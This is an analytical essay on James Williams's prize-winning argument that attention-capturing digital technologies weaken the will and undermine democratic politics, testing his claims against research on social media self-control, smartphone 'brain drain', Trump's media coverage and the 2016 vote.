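# James Williams's Nine Dots Prize answer: are digital technologies making politics impossible?

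## What did the prize ask, and where did Williams's answer start?

The Nine Dots Prize is a Cambridge-based award for the best short answer to a set question about a current problem. The Kadas Prize Foundation, an English charity, funds it, and the winner receives US$100,000 and a contract to turn the answer into a book. James Williams, a former Google employee who was then writing a doctorate at Oxford, won the inaugural prize in May 2017. He answered the question "Are digital technologies making politics impossible?" with a qualified yes. Williams argued that the products people use every day compete for their attention, and that this competition weakens the human will, on which democratic politics depends. His book on the subject, *Stand Out of Our Light*, came out a year later.

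The prize's board announced the question on 21 October 2016 and gave entrants until 31 January 2017 to answer it in 3,000 words, with an outline of the book that might follow. In the launch notice, *Are digital technologies making politics impossible?* (Cambridge University Press, 2016), the board's chair, the Cambridge classicist Simon Goldhill, told entrants they could reject the premise as long as they engaged with it fully. The judges did not know who had written each entry, so past work and institution would count for nothing, as the prize's manager, Tinkler (2016), explained in *Announcing the Nine Dots Prize*. Tinkler added that the prize money would give the winner time to write. The prize received more than 700 entries.

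The clearest account of what the board meant by "impossible" comes from one of its members, the Cambridge political scientist David Runciman. In *David Runciman on the Nine Dots Prize question*, Runciman (2016) wrote that it was hard to live through the age of Brexit and Donald Trump without feeling that something had gone wrong with democracy. He wrote that people looked for someone to blame, when the fault might lie with "the machines through which we increasingly communicate". But he also thought that a visitor from the early 1990s would find the politics of 2016 strangely familiar, and that some people in Silicon Valley would be glad to see technology bypass politics altogether. He called a Trump presidency unlikely eight days before Trump won, when most of the entry period was still to run.

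### From Google to the essay

Williams had spent more than ten years at Google. He won the company's highest honour for his work on advertising products and tools, according to the award notice, the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII student James Williams wins inaugural $100,000 Nine Dots Prize* (2017). A later biography, the Nine Dots Prize's *Dr James Williams*, specifies that this work was on search advertising. He moved to Oxford while still working for Google in London. In an interview, Nautilus's *Modern Media Is a DoS Attack on Your Free Will* (2017), he said his doubts began in 2012, when he came to think that technology platforms were reviving an old idea of advertising, in which the aim is to get as much of people's time and attention as possible. In 2014 he co-founded Time Well Spent, a campaign for design that respects users' attention, and his doctoral work was on the ethics of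 persuasion by technology.

The public part of the prize essay consists of two extracts totalling fewer than 400 words. In the first, Williams argues that digital technologies favour impulses over intentions, that is, what a person is drawn to at the moment over what the same person would choose on reflection. In the short term this keeps people from doing what they want to do. In the longer term it can keep them from living as they want, and can wear down their capacity to reflect and to govern themselves. He concludes that this works against "all forms of politics worth having". The phrase "worth having" limits the claim, because elections, parties and the shouting that Runciman described could all continue. In the second extract, Williams turns to remedies and calls for a "freedom of attention".

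The extracts leave out most of the middle of the argument, which explains how all this comes about and can be found in the book. The Cambridge research centre that supports the prize says the book began with the essay (CRASSH's *The question*, 2018). Williams wrote the book in under a year, which he compared to a sprint at the end of the marathon of his thesis. The thesis has the essay's subtitle as its title, and its conclusion repeats much of the second extract. An even earlier version appeared in October 2015 in a post for an Oxford blog, Practical Ethics' *Why It’s OK to Block Ads*. The post describes the competition for attention and its effects on the individual in sentences that reappear almost word for word in the essay and the book.

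Williams's account of the mechanism is older than the Brexit referendum and Trump's election. Deller (2018) reports in *Nine Dots Prize winner James Williams on Stand Out of Our Light* that the book's political side was new to his thinking, "a new branch on the tree". He did not build the theory to explain the 2016 votes, which counts in its favour, but he did not derive it from a study of voters either.

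### How advertising's measures became everyone's

In his book, Williams begins with the American economist Herbert Simon, who pointed out in 1971 that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". People welcome new information and have attention to spare when information is scarce, but attention becomes the scarce resource once information is abundant.

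In *Stand Out of Our Light*, Williams (2018) argues that the abundance of information matters relative to how much people can process, not relative to earlier times. He illustrates this with Tetris, the video game in which the player turns and stacks falling blocks. The supply of blocks is infinite from the start, and this does no harm. The player loses because the blocks fall faster and faster, until there is no time to steer them. On this view, the main danger of abundant information is that people lose control over where their attention goes. Williams is less worried that it uses up their attention.

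Advertisers bought attention long before the internet, but they could not see what they were getting. Williams repeats department-store owner John Wanamaker's complaint that half his advertising money was wasted and he did not know which half. Audience diaries and survey panels helped a little, but they were very expensive. The web, where the first banner advertisement appeared in October 1994, made it possible to record what each visitor did. Much of this depended on the cookie, a small file that a website places in the visitor's browser. Programmers created it to let online shops track a customer's basket from page to page, but advertisers soon used it to follow people from site to site. In 1997 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, proposed eliminating third-party cookies. The advertising industry was alarmed, and the cookies stayed. By 2014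 Google's advertising platform could track whether someone who had seen a company's advertisement later walked into its shop.

Product designers came to care about advertising's numbers through analytics software, such as Google Analytics, which showed a website's advertising figures on the same screen as all its other figures. The advertising figures were engagement metrics: clicks, time on site, and impressions, meaning the number of times something appears in front of a user. Because these numbers were readily available, they became the ordinary way to judge a whole site. Williams's thesis, *Freedom and Persuasion in the Attention Economy* (2017), gives a fuller account. Google offered the basic version of Analytics free because advertisers who used it tended to spend more on Google's advertisements. At the same time, A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of something to two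 groups of people and keeps the one that scores higher, spread from advertisements to colours, images, menus and button placement. Companies needed a score for these tests and already had the advertising metrics, so a site could shift a long way towards capturing attention without anyone having decided that it should.

Williams describes the change in advertising as a move from "underwriting" to "overwriting". On American public radio, a sponsor's message must be short, run before or after the programme, match its style, and not tell listeners to do anything. The sponsor's money supports a programme whose purpose someone else has chosen. Online, he argues, advertising's purposes have replaced those of the medium. Some publishers now produce articles only to sell advertisements, and older publishers have had to copy their headlines and autoplay videos to survive. Blocking the advertisements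 therefore gives limited protection, since the user still gets a product designed around them.

A reader of the 2015 post disputed this, arguing that advertisers gain little if a visitor stays six minutes instead of four. The reader wrote that advertisers want an accurate profile of the visitor, and that tracking is the greater threat. Another reader, who claimed more than fifteen years in digital media, replied that page views and time spent do drive product design, while targeting is mostly a separate matter of collecting data. Two anonymous comments don't settle the question, but I think the second is more convincing about design. The two concerns are also compatible, because a longer visit gives a site more advertisements to sell and more behaviour to record.

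Williams does not object to all advertising either. In the thesis he separates advertising that pursues attention from advertising that serves an intention. Someone who searches for a train-shaped baking pan and sees an advertisement from a shop that sells one gets help with what they were already trying to do. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, predicted in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers. Williams credits Google with largely avoiding this by ranking advertisements on a quality score as well as on the advertiser's bid. The exemption is convenient for Williams, who worked in search advertising, but it is also consistent with his argument that the problem comes from the goal a design serves. Persuasive design starts from a model of users' thoughts or behaviour and aims to change them. Williams says in the book that it is not bad in itself,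 and that governments can use it to help people make better decisions.

In his view, competition makes it harmful. If many products compete for the same hours of a person's day, a designer who leaves the user's weak points alone will lose to one who exploits them. Psychologists have catalogued these weak points. For instance, people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and they compare themselves with others. Williams gave Nautilus the example of Snapchat's streaks, which count how many days in a row two friends have exchanged pictures.

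Williams treats the variable reward as the central device. He takes it from *Hooked*, a manual by Nir Eyal that teaches designers to form habits in four stages: a trigger, an action, a variable reward, and an "investment" of time or money by the user. People repeat an action more often when its rewards are random. A person who pulls down a social media feed to refresh it may find a message from a friend, some news, or nothing of interest, and the uncertainty is a reason to pull again. Slot machines work the same way, except that the social media user gives up attention instead of money, a little at a time, for a service that seems free.

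Eyal's manual is good evidence of what some designers try to do, but weaker evidence of how well they succeed. In his chapter, Williams does not estimate how much of the time people spend on feeds is due to the random timing of the rewards and how much to the friends and news they find there.

### The faulty GPS

Williams illustrates what is wrong with a product of this kind by asking readers to imagine a new car GPS. It works on the first trip. On the second it takes the driver several streets from the right address, and on the third it takes them miles away, to the opposite side of town. When the driver gives up and asks for the way home, it plots a route of several hours to a different city, at which point any reasonable person would return it to the shop.

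Williams says phones and websites also direct people, though through information instead of streets. Users may want to learn the piano or spend more time with their families, but the goals on the designers' dashboards are views, time on site and clicks. He calls this a "misalignment" between people's goals for themselves and the goals built into their technologies. Unlike the GPS, such a product may be working perfectly when it steers people toward goals that someone else has chosen.

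The comparison is weaker than it looks in one respect. A driver types in a destination, so we can tell whether the device has missed it, but most feeds have no place to enter one. Someone who opens a video site after work, wanting only to be amused, may get exactly what they wanted. Williams allows that people do not always know where they want to go in life, and says that technology should then help them find out in their own way. He adds that no one wakes up wondering how much time they can spend on social media. That is surely right, but it proves less than he needs, because people may still want the things that fill the time, and time on site is a bad goal only where it differs from what users value.

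Williams has some evidence for his claim. Time Well Spent worked with Moment, an app that records how long people spend in other apps. They showed 200,000 people their totals and asked them to rate the apps they used most. Nautilus reports that, on average, people were least happy with the apps that took up most of their time. But people who install such a tracker may well be uneasy about their phones already, and seeing the total could lower the rating. So the result fits Williams's claim, but it is weak evidence about users in general.

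### Orwell and Huxley

People would return the GPS, but they keep the phone, partly because its detours are pleasant. Williams draws here on the American media critic Neil Postman, whose *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) compared two novels about the loss of freedom. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes a state that rules by force and fear. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, people give up their freedom because they enjoy what they get in exchange. Postman thought Huxley had foreseen the more likely danger. Both the essay and the book quote Huxley's later complaint that the defenders of freedom had forgotten man's "almost infinite appetite for distractions". In his statement on winning the prize, Williams said that the Huxleyan threats now posed "the far greater risk".

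The contrast helps him explain why so few people had raised the alarm. Societies have long experience of censorship and force, and their laws reflect it. Williams told Nautilus that the First Amendment to the American constitution protects freedom of speech but not necessarily freedom of attention, because little stood in the way of people's attention when the amendment was written. The danger Huxley described can also arise without a tyrant, although Williams thinks power over attention has ended up in very few hands. When he was writing, Facebook had more than two billion users, and Facebook and Google together accounted for 85 per cent of the growth in internet advertising.

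But pleasing or persuading people is not the same as oppressing or forcing them. In the thesis, Williams defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence people that leaves them free to respond as they wish. If the designers of feeds are only persuading their users, the users are still free to put the phone down, and Postman's contrast cannot show otherwise. Williams needs a further argument that being persuaded in this way, many times a day and for years, damages people's capacity to refuse.

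## How does capturing attention weaken self-government, on his account?

Williams's argument about politics has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Digital technologies favour people's impulses over their intentions.
2. Over time, this weakens the will, meaning the capacity to set goals and act on them.
3. The authority of a democratic government rests on the will of the people.
4. The attention economy, in which digital products compete for people's time and attention, therefore undermines democracy.

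Williams states the first two premises and the conclusion in the public extracts of the essay. The third comes from the book, where he cites Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which makes the will of the people the basis of a government's authority.

Williams writes in the essay that the weakening of the will "militates against the possibility" of all forms of politics worth having, meaning that it makes such politics harder but does not rule it out. The prize's organisers put the conclusion more strongly. According to the press release that the Oxford Internet Institute carried in May 2017, Williams argues that digital technologies are making all such forms of politics "impossible". CRASSH (2017) used the same wording to advertise a talk he gave that October.

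Williams uses the word "impossible" in the book when he argues that people cannot now achieve any political reform worth having until they reform the systems that guide their attention. But he also calls that reform a political task, and if distracted citizens cannot achieve any worthwhile reform, they cannot achieve this one either. His remedies make sense only on the essay's weaker wording, which leaves citizens with enough self-control to act.

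### The iTrainer

In the book, Williams introduces the second premise with a story about himself. In high school in Texas, he loaded Tetris onto the graphing calculator he needed for calculus. Soon he was opening the game without deciding to. He fell behind, hid the problem out of embarrassment, and failed a test for the first time.

He then asks how someone would make a whole society as impulsive and weak-willed as possible. His answer is an "impulsivity training device", the iTrainer. It fits in a pocket and delivers an endless supply of small rewards, from pictures of cats to infuriating news, and it adapts to each user to hold their attention longer. People resist at first, but after several years of daily use they become impulsive and weak-willed. An inventor who wanted to go further would make it profitable for other people to supply the rewards. Williams describes the results with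 figures from research on smartphones. Nine people in ten never leave home without the device, almost half say they could not live without it, and they spend a third of their waking lives on it.

In his thought experiment, Williams assumes what he needs to prove. He stipulates that the iTrainer trains impulsivity, but the figures measure only how much people use their phones, and someone can use a tool all day without becoming weaker-willed.

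Williams suggests how the damage might happen. Religion and custom used to set limits on people's behaviour, and those who have given these up must set their own. According to the "ego-depletion" hypothesis, willpower is finite, so a person who uses it to resist a phone has less left for everything else. Psychologists were already disputing that hypothesis when the book came out. Williams also quotes the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that people learn to control their behaviour only if they grow up in surroundings that reward self-control.

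These explanations point to different kinds of harm. Depleted willpower can recover, whereas a child who never learns self-control may lack it for life. Williams covers both in the essay when he writes that digital technologies undermine "the operation and even development" of the will. His comparisons also differ in whether the harm lasts. In the book and in his interview with Nautilus, he likens the attention economy to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a computer with so many requests that it cannot respond to anyone else. When the requests stop, the computer works as before. The iTrainer, however, permanently changes its users. The difference matters for politics because citizens whose will is only temporarily overloaded can put their phones away before an election and think.

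### Three levels of attention

Williams believes the everyday word "distraction" covers only the shallowest harms. He therefore broadens attention to mean something close to the will, following the psychologist William James, who called the effort of attention "the essential phenomenon of will". Williams divides this wider attention into three levels, which he calls lights. The spotlight lets people do what they want to do, the starlight lets them be who they want to be, and the daylight lets them define their goals.

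In one of Williams's examples of how the spotlight of attention fails, a reader visits a news site for the latest on the government's attempt to reform tax policy, but clicks instead on a nearby headline and photograph promising celebrity gossip. Williams calls this functional distraction, and he grants that an isolated case is unlikely to threaten anyone's will.

Williams ends the tax story there, but it can be extended. Suppose the reader thinks of herself as a responsible citizen and clicks on the gossip every day for a year. She is no longer living the way she means to, which Williams calls existential distraction. One sign of it is pettiness, or pursuing a minor goal as though it mattered for its own sake. Williams noticed this in himself when he began writing posts to collect "likes". The reader might return to the tax debate and find that she cares only whether her party is winning.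 At this level she can still notice that something has gone wrong and correct it.

Epistemic distraction, the loss of what Williams calls daylight, weakens the capacities people need to form goals at all, such as reflection, memory, prediction and reasoning. He draws on the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. Frankfurt calls a creature without such higher desires a wanton, and Williams thinks extreme epistemic distraction leads to this condition. A reader in this condition would no longer ask what a fair tax would be, or whether she ought to care. Williams suggests that phones contribute by filling the idle moments in which people might otherwise reflect. He cites an estimate that users check them 150 times a day.

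Williams says in the book that he is making no scientific claim with these distinctions, and he told Nautilus that they are "more a heuristic". That is reasonable for a new vocabulary, although Akasapriya (2018), reviewing the book for the *Western Buddhist Review*, remarked that Buddhism already has a rich language of attention, including a scheme of fifty-one mental events. But Williams also uses the distinctions to make a causal claim, that a year of functional distraction turns into existential and then epistemic distraction, and naming the levels does not support it. He also gives no way to tell whether a person's daylight has dimmed. The chapter on daylight covers false news, lower test scores, anxiety about email and public outrage, and it is hard to think of a bad effect of technology that would not fit.

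### Don't people choose what they use?

One objection to the first premise is that people spend time on these products because they like them. When Nautilus asked Williams whether people just need more self-discipline, he answered that thousands of skilled designers, statisticians and engineers go to work every day to undermine willpower, so it is unrealistic to ask for more of it. His answer will not persuade anyone who doubts that these people succeed.

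A 2020 experiment by three American economists gives him better support. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used it in *Digital Addiction* (2021) to estimate how much social media use comes from failures of self-control, and returned to it in a policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026). About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some could also use the app to set themselves optional daily limits, which took effect the next day. In this group, 89 per cent set limits, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who were already doing exactly what they wanted would have no reason to pay for limits.

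For three weeks, the economists also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. These people cut it by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that using social media now makes people use more of it later. From both results, the economists estimated that participants would spend 48 minutes a day less on social media, a drop of 31 per cent, if they had no self-control problems.

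So impulse does defeat intention, but by this estimate weak self-control explains less than a third of the time spent. The effect also varied widely, adding less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. Participants were recruited through Facebook advertisements and were not typical of American adults, though the estimate rose when the economists adjusted for this. The experiment also predates much of the growth of short videos, which may be harder to resist.

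Allcott and colleagues add that people can overuse a product and still gain a great deal from it. They put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Williams rejects this kind of comparison in the book, arguing that weighing benefits against costs would concede that technology may work against its users so long as it offers them "a few consolation prizes". But benefits as large as these estimates suggest are more than consolation prizes. Still, using a platform does not prove that people approve of it, because some who would prefer that it did not exist stay on it for fear of missing out. More willpower would not free them from this collective trap.

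The experiment gives less support to the second premise. Participants who set limits knew what they wanted to want and used a tool that helped them get it. In Williams's terms, their spotlight was failing while their daylight worked. Those who wanted no change may be content, or they may have lost the capacity to notice a problem, and Williams's three levels give no way to tell which.

Other evidence suggests that people can pull back. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German experiment in which participants gave up their smartphones for a week, used them for an hour less each day, or carried on as usual. Both kinds of restriction increased life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety. Four months later, the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. The participants reported their own phone use, which people often do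 inaccurately, and the researchers measured mood, not willpower. Still, on Williams's account, years with an iTrainer should have left people less able to benefit from such a small change.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for a gap between users' impulses and their intentions in what a feed shows them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen by predicting what the user would engage with, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, users said whether they wanted to see more like it. They rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18.

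Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people stay longer. Ranking by engagement matched what users said they wanted tolerably well for tweets in general, but for political tweets it did worse than simply showing the newest. This supports Williams's argument on politics, where it most needs support. However, the differences are small, and quick answers about some twenty tweets are only a rough measure of what someone wants on reflection.

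### Evidence of lost capacity

In the book, Williams relies on two findings in particular to argue that distraction reduces mental capacity itself. One is a Hewlett-Packard study in which distractions lowered office workers' IQ scores by 10 points, twice the drop recorded for people smoking marijuana. He cites a 2009 *Harvard Business Review* article rather than the study itself. In his earlier Nautilus interview, he made the comparison with "long-term" marijuana use, but the book omits that qualifier. More importantly, a score taken under distraction measures only how well people think while they are being interrupted, not how well they think afterwards, so I would give the finding no weight as evidence of a damaged will.

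The other finding has had much more scrutiny. Ward and colleagues reported in 2017 that having their own smartphone nearby reduced people's working memory and their ability to solve new problems, even when they did not check it, an effect they called "brain drain". *The mere presence of a smartphone reduces basal attentional performance* reports that Ruiz Pardo and Minda later repeated the second of Ward's two experiments with the same tasks and conditions and found no such effect. That paper also describes work by Hartmann and colleagues, who found no overall effect on short-term memory or on remembering to do things later. Its own experiment, as the title indicates, found that a phone's presence reduced attention. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* mentions a study in which a phone's presence sometimes helped.

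Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023), in *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?*, pooled 43 effects from 22 studies and found that smartphones harm performance overall, though not equally in every kind of task. Their average combines studies of using a phone with studies of having one nearby, so it is weaker support for the claim that a phone's mere presence harms performance. The effect is probably real, but smaller and less consistent than Williams's one sentence about it implies. People can also avoid it by leaving the phone in another room, so it fits the denial-of-service attack better than the iTrainer.

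Williams does not think his case should wait for such studies. In the book he argues that technology changes too fast, and its users differ too much, for anyone to trace particular harms to particular designs. He compares demanding randomised trials to asking for proof that an approaching army has bullets in its guns. He also says he is not claiming that technology "rewires" the brain, and that his moral claims do not depend on addiction. This is a fair defence of his view that products should not work against their users, because that view needs no trial to support it. But the second premise is that these products weaken a capacity, and a critic is entitled to ask how he knows that.

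### From one person's will to the people's

Even if the attention economy did weaken individual wills, it would not follow that it harms democracy, because the word "will" changes meaning between the second premise and the third. Frankfurt uses it to mean how one person's desires fit together. In Article 21, the people express their will through periodic and genuine elections. In this electoral sense, the will of impulsive voters is as good as anyone's, and a government they elect has full authority.

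Williams draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's idea of the general will, which is what citizens will together when they are concerned with the common interest. Williams acknowledges that the general will is more than the sum of individual wills, and that what someone wants privately can conflict with what they want as a citizen. He therefore says that an account of frustrated individuals, however many, will not be enough. He also takes up Rousseau's picture of society as a body with a "common sensorium" that coordinates its parts, and compares damage to citizenship to short-circuiting the body's nervous system.

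The picture does not show that weak individual wills produce a weak general will. Williams mentions the Abilene Paradox, in which a group settles on something its members do not want. But the members' own wills may be sound, so this is an example of collective failure without the individual failure he describes. A group may also act well even though its members' wills are weak. Williams praises commitment devices, such as the ropes that held Odysseus to the mast, and constitutions and parliamentary procedure constrain a country in a similar way. A legislature can spend months on a tax bill even if our reader never finishes the article about it. This protection is limited, since legislators want her vote and will notice what she reads.

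Williams's argument about the starlight is more promising. He argues that a society can lose its sense of a shared identity, as a person can, and that its members then struggle to see what they have in common. Rousseau warned that people fail to find the general will when they divide into groups and abandon their membership of the whole. People could divide in this way even if they had excellent self-control.

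It might happen even if designers did as Williams asks and served users' intentions instead of their impulses. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a larger pool might give a better result. Their finding still suggests that what people want on reflection can be as partisan as what they click on, while Rousseau requires citizens to want something for the whole community.

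## Do Trump and Brexit show what he says they show?

Williams believes the kind of division Rousseau feared had become plain by 2016, and his main example is Donald Trump. In *The Starlight*, the book's chapter on values and identity, he calls Trump "very straightforwardly an embodiment of the dynamics of clickbait" and the "logical product (though not endpoint)" of media that depend on impulse and compete for a fixed supply of attention. In his view, commentators misread Trump by treating him as a source of information, good or bad. Trump measured his success by rally crowds and retweets, and "content is incidental to effect".

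In the book, Williams describes how Trump used Twitter to draw reporters away from stories that embarrassed him and, during the campaign, posted in bursts that filled news programmes and left his rivals little airtime. Williams cites an estimate that Trump had received almost $2 billion of free coverage by eight months before the election. He also counts the campaign's voter suppression messages to African Americans on Facebook as "highly targeted functional distraction". This example fits badly, because a message that puts people off voting works through its content.

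Williams also watched his acquaintances in Texas change. These religious people, who voted on moral values, at first rejected Trump as morally unacceptable, but within a few months they had set that objection aside for the sake of a political win. When a video emerged of Trump bragging about sexual assault, they barely reacted, and posted that they cared more about what Hillary Clinton had done. Williams sees this as the same pettiness he had noticed in his own pursuit of "likes".

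A more charitable reading is that Williams's acquaintances changed their minds for moral reasons. A voter who thinks abortion is a grave wrong may support a man she finds repellent because he will appoint judges, who serve for decades. She may be mistaken, but she is weighing one moral aim against another. Williams does not report his acquaintances' reasons. He saw their change of mind on social media, which does not show that social media caused it.

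### From outrage to populism

Williams's wider explanation starts with moral outrage, which he defines as anger and an impulse to judge, punish and shame. It helped small nomadic groups cooperate and hold their members to account. Online, it spreads because people are more likely to share news that arouses them, so they will probably pass on an infuriating story rather than an equally bad but saddening one. His main example is the American dentist who killed a lion called Cecil in Zimbabwe in July 2015. Twitter users posted 670,000 tweets about Cecil in 24 hours, an actress tweeted the dentist's address, and someone spray-painted his house.

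Williams adds that phones show people news of everyone else's misdeeds, whereas less than 5 per cent of people will ever experience "a truly moral misdeed" themselves. That figure can't be right, since far more people than that have been robbed, cheated or seriously lied to. He cites "Morality in Everyday Life", a dataset from Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues. A study of everyday life could show how often people encounter wrongdoing on ordinary days, but not how many will encounter it in their lifetimes. Williams has probably confused the two. His broader point still holds, because phones do show people many more wrongs than they would otherwise see.

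Williams concedes that outrage sometimes serves justice. He says it helped remove Hosni Mubarak from power in Egypt in 2011, started a national conversation about race and policing after the shooting of Trayvon Martin in 2012, and gained a hearing for the women who accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein in 2017. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum approves of anger that soon gives way to thinking about how to improve things, a shift she calls the "Transition". Williams argues that online outrage rarely gets that far, because anger, unlike patience, sells advertisements. But by his own account the Weinstein case led to widespread reflection on harassment and power at work, so outrage on the same platforms can at least sometimes lead to the Transition.

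Williams sees a "disunity of identity" in politics. He thinks "polarization" is the wrong word for it, because that suggests people merely disagree about policy. Once outrage turns this division into a moral one, each group is tempted to claim that it alone is the real people. That claim is what the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller means by populism. Williams finds it on the right in talk of "real Americans" and on the left in the slogan "the 99%".

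Williams quotes Müller's warning that explaining populism by anger and frustration treats citizens as patients and neglects the duty to reason with them. The warning is awkward for Williams because his own explanation also relies on anger, though he blames the media, not the voters. He can reply that outrage only "clears the way" for populism, but then something else must explain why populists succeed in one place and fail in another.

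### How much does he say about Brexit?

Williams says very little about Brexit in his book. The index lists it on a single page, where he quotes Nigel Farage, a leader of the campaign to leave the European Union, hailing the result as a "victory for real people". This is a good example of populism in Müller's sense. But Farage said it after the vote, and it is no evidence of why 52 per cent of voters chose to leave.

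Williams's interviews add little. He told Nautilus that Western democracies were moving towards populism, that they all had in common "their major form of media", and that he could hardly imagine the same thing happening in the age of television. He didn't mention Brexit or Trump in that interview. Deller's interview discusses Trump but not Brexit, as does the published description of the Talking Politics podcast *The Nine Dots Winner*.

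The argument from a common factor is weak because Western democacies also shared a financial crisis, ageing populations and disputes over immigration. When the interviewer asked about radio in the 1930s, Williams agreed that it had been a huge factor in Hitler's rise. If so, populism can rise without digital media, although they may still speed it up.

Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020), in *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion*, describe research on Liverpool, where many people boycotted the *Sun*, an anti-European tabloid, over its false reporting of a 1989 football stadium disaster. Attitudes to the European Union became more favourable there than in comparable places without a boycott. The finding concerns attitudes, not the referendum vote, but it suggests that any media explanation of Brexit has to include newspapers as well as digital media.

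### What was digital about the free coverage?

The $2 billion estimate is also less digital than Williams's use of it suggests, because it covers television and print as well as social media. CNNMoney's *Donald Trump has earned $2 billion in free media coverage, study shows* (2016) reports that the *New York Times* calculated it from two companies' data, including that of mediaQuant, which measures publicity. Over nine months Trump received coverage worth $1.898 billion, against $746 million for Clinton and $313 million for Ted Cruz, his closest Republican rival. Trump had spent only $10 million on television advertising, while Jeb Bush had spent $82 million and received $214 million in coverage.

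These sums are what the coverage would have cost as advertising, adjusted for tone. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Marketing firms make dubious judges of campaign coverage* (2016), mediaQuant might value a favourable story at 45 per cent of the advertising rate and a hostile one at 14 per cent, so even a front page calling Trump the Antichrist would add to his total. By May, the firm's separate prominence score, which journalists mostly ignored, was 98 out of 100 for Trump and 97 for Clinton. Fortune (2016) reported that Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies the press, valued Trump's coverage at only about $55 million, partly because it looked at just eight major outlets. The Center still concluded that free coverage had lifted him to the top of the polls before voting began. The dollar figures are unreliable, but Trump's lead over his Republican rivals is not in doubt.

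Television's share of Trump's earned media may have been smaller than people assume. MediaPost's *Trump Retains Earned Media Edge To End* (2016) gives mediaQuant's figures for October 2016, when online news made up $295.7 million of his $559.5 million total and broadcast television $93.9 million. But "online news" presumably includes newspapers' and broadcasters' own websites, and a reporter's decision to cover a rally is the same whether the story runs in print or online. Clinton's total that month was $502.2 million, so Trump's advantage had become small by then.

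A better test of the digital part is whether activity on Twitter led to coverage elsewhere. In *Trump, Twitter, and news media responsiveness*, Wells, Shah and colleagues (2020) counted daily stories about four candidates in 24 American outlets from June 2015 to May 2016. They compared Trump's lead over Cruz in retweets with his lead in coverage the same day, the next day and two days later, allowing for polls, debates and campaign events. When Trump's retweet lead grew, so did his coverage lead two days later in all six groups of outlets, from the far right to the left, although the result was only marginally significant in one group. The next-day results were weaker. Trump also tended to tweet more after his coverage lead shrank, which suggests that he used Twitter to regain coverage.

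Bernie Sanders's retweets largely kept pace with Trump's, but he got no comparable boost in coverage. Wells and colleagues attribute the difference to Trump's abrasive and sensational style and the way journalists responded to it. This supports Williams's comparison with clickbait, but it also shows that online attention was not enough by itself. Editors had to respond to it, and they had their own commercial reasons to do so. Williams opens his chapter by quoting Les Moonves, the head of CBS, who said that Trump's candidacy "may not be good for America, but it's damn good for CBS". Television networks had been selling audiences to advertisers for decades before Twitter.

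The coverage seems to have mattered in the primaries. Mother Jones' *Yes, Trump Owes His Rise Partly to a Gullible Media* describes a study by the political scientists Kevin Reuning and Nick Dietrich, who compared daily cable news coverage, online searches and polls in the 2012 and 2016 Republican races. They found that more coverage moved the polls, not the other way round. Together with the retweet study, this makes it plausible that Twitter influenced Republican voters through television, though neither study covers both steps.

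Later research also supports Williams's claim that Trump tweeted to deflect attention. Lewandowsky and colleagues examined the first two years of his presidency, when the special prosecutor Robert Mueller was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. On days when the *New York Times* and ABC News covered the investigation more, Trump tweeted more about China, jobs and immigration. Each extra mention of these topics was followed by almost half a mention fewer of "Russia" or "Mueller" in the next day's *Times*. Coverage of Brexit, which posed no threat to Trump, showed no such pattern. The evidence that his tweets reduced the coverage is weaker than the evidence that he responded to it, and is only borderline for each outlet separately. The study is observational, so some other event could have affected both the tweets and the news.

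### Did attention online bring him votes?

Twitter could change how candidates campaign and what journalists cover without changing many votes. Williams describes Trump as a product of the attention economy, which could be true even if the attention economy did not win Trump the election. But readers could easily take Williams to mean that it did, and the evidence on votes is much less favourable to Williams.

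In *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2018) used face-to-face national surveys from 1996 to 2016 to compare how the Republican vote had changed among internet users and non-users. Trump's share was 8 percentage points higher than Mitt Romney's in 2012 among non-users, and 4 points lower among users. The samples were small, so the true difference between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from 34 points in this direction to about 10 points in the other. But the result pointed the same way when they compared people by whether they had seen campaign news online, and when they predicted internet use from age, education and other characteristics.

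If the internet affects only the people who use it, these figures make it unlikely that it helped Trump much. Boxell and colleagues state that assumption and point out that television could have carried material from social media to people who were never online. The retweet study suggests this route. Their comparison would miss it, because they would count a retired viewer who saw Trump's tweets on cable news as someone the internet had not reached.

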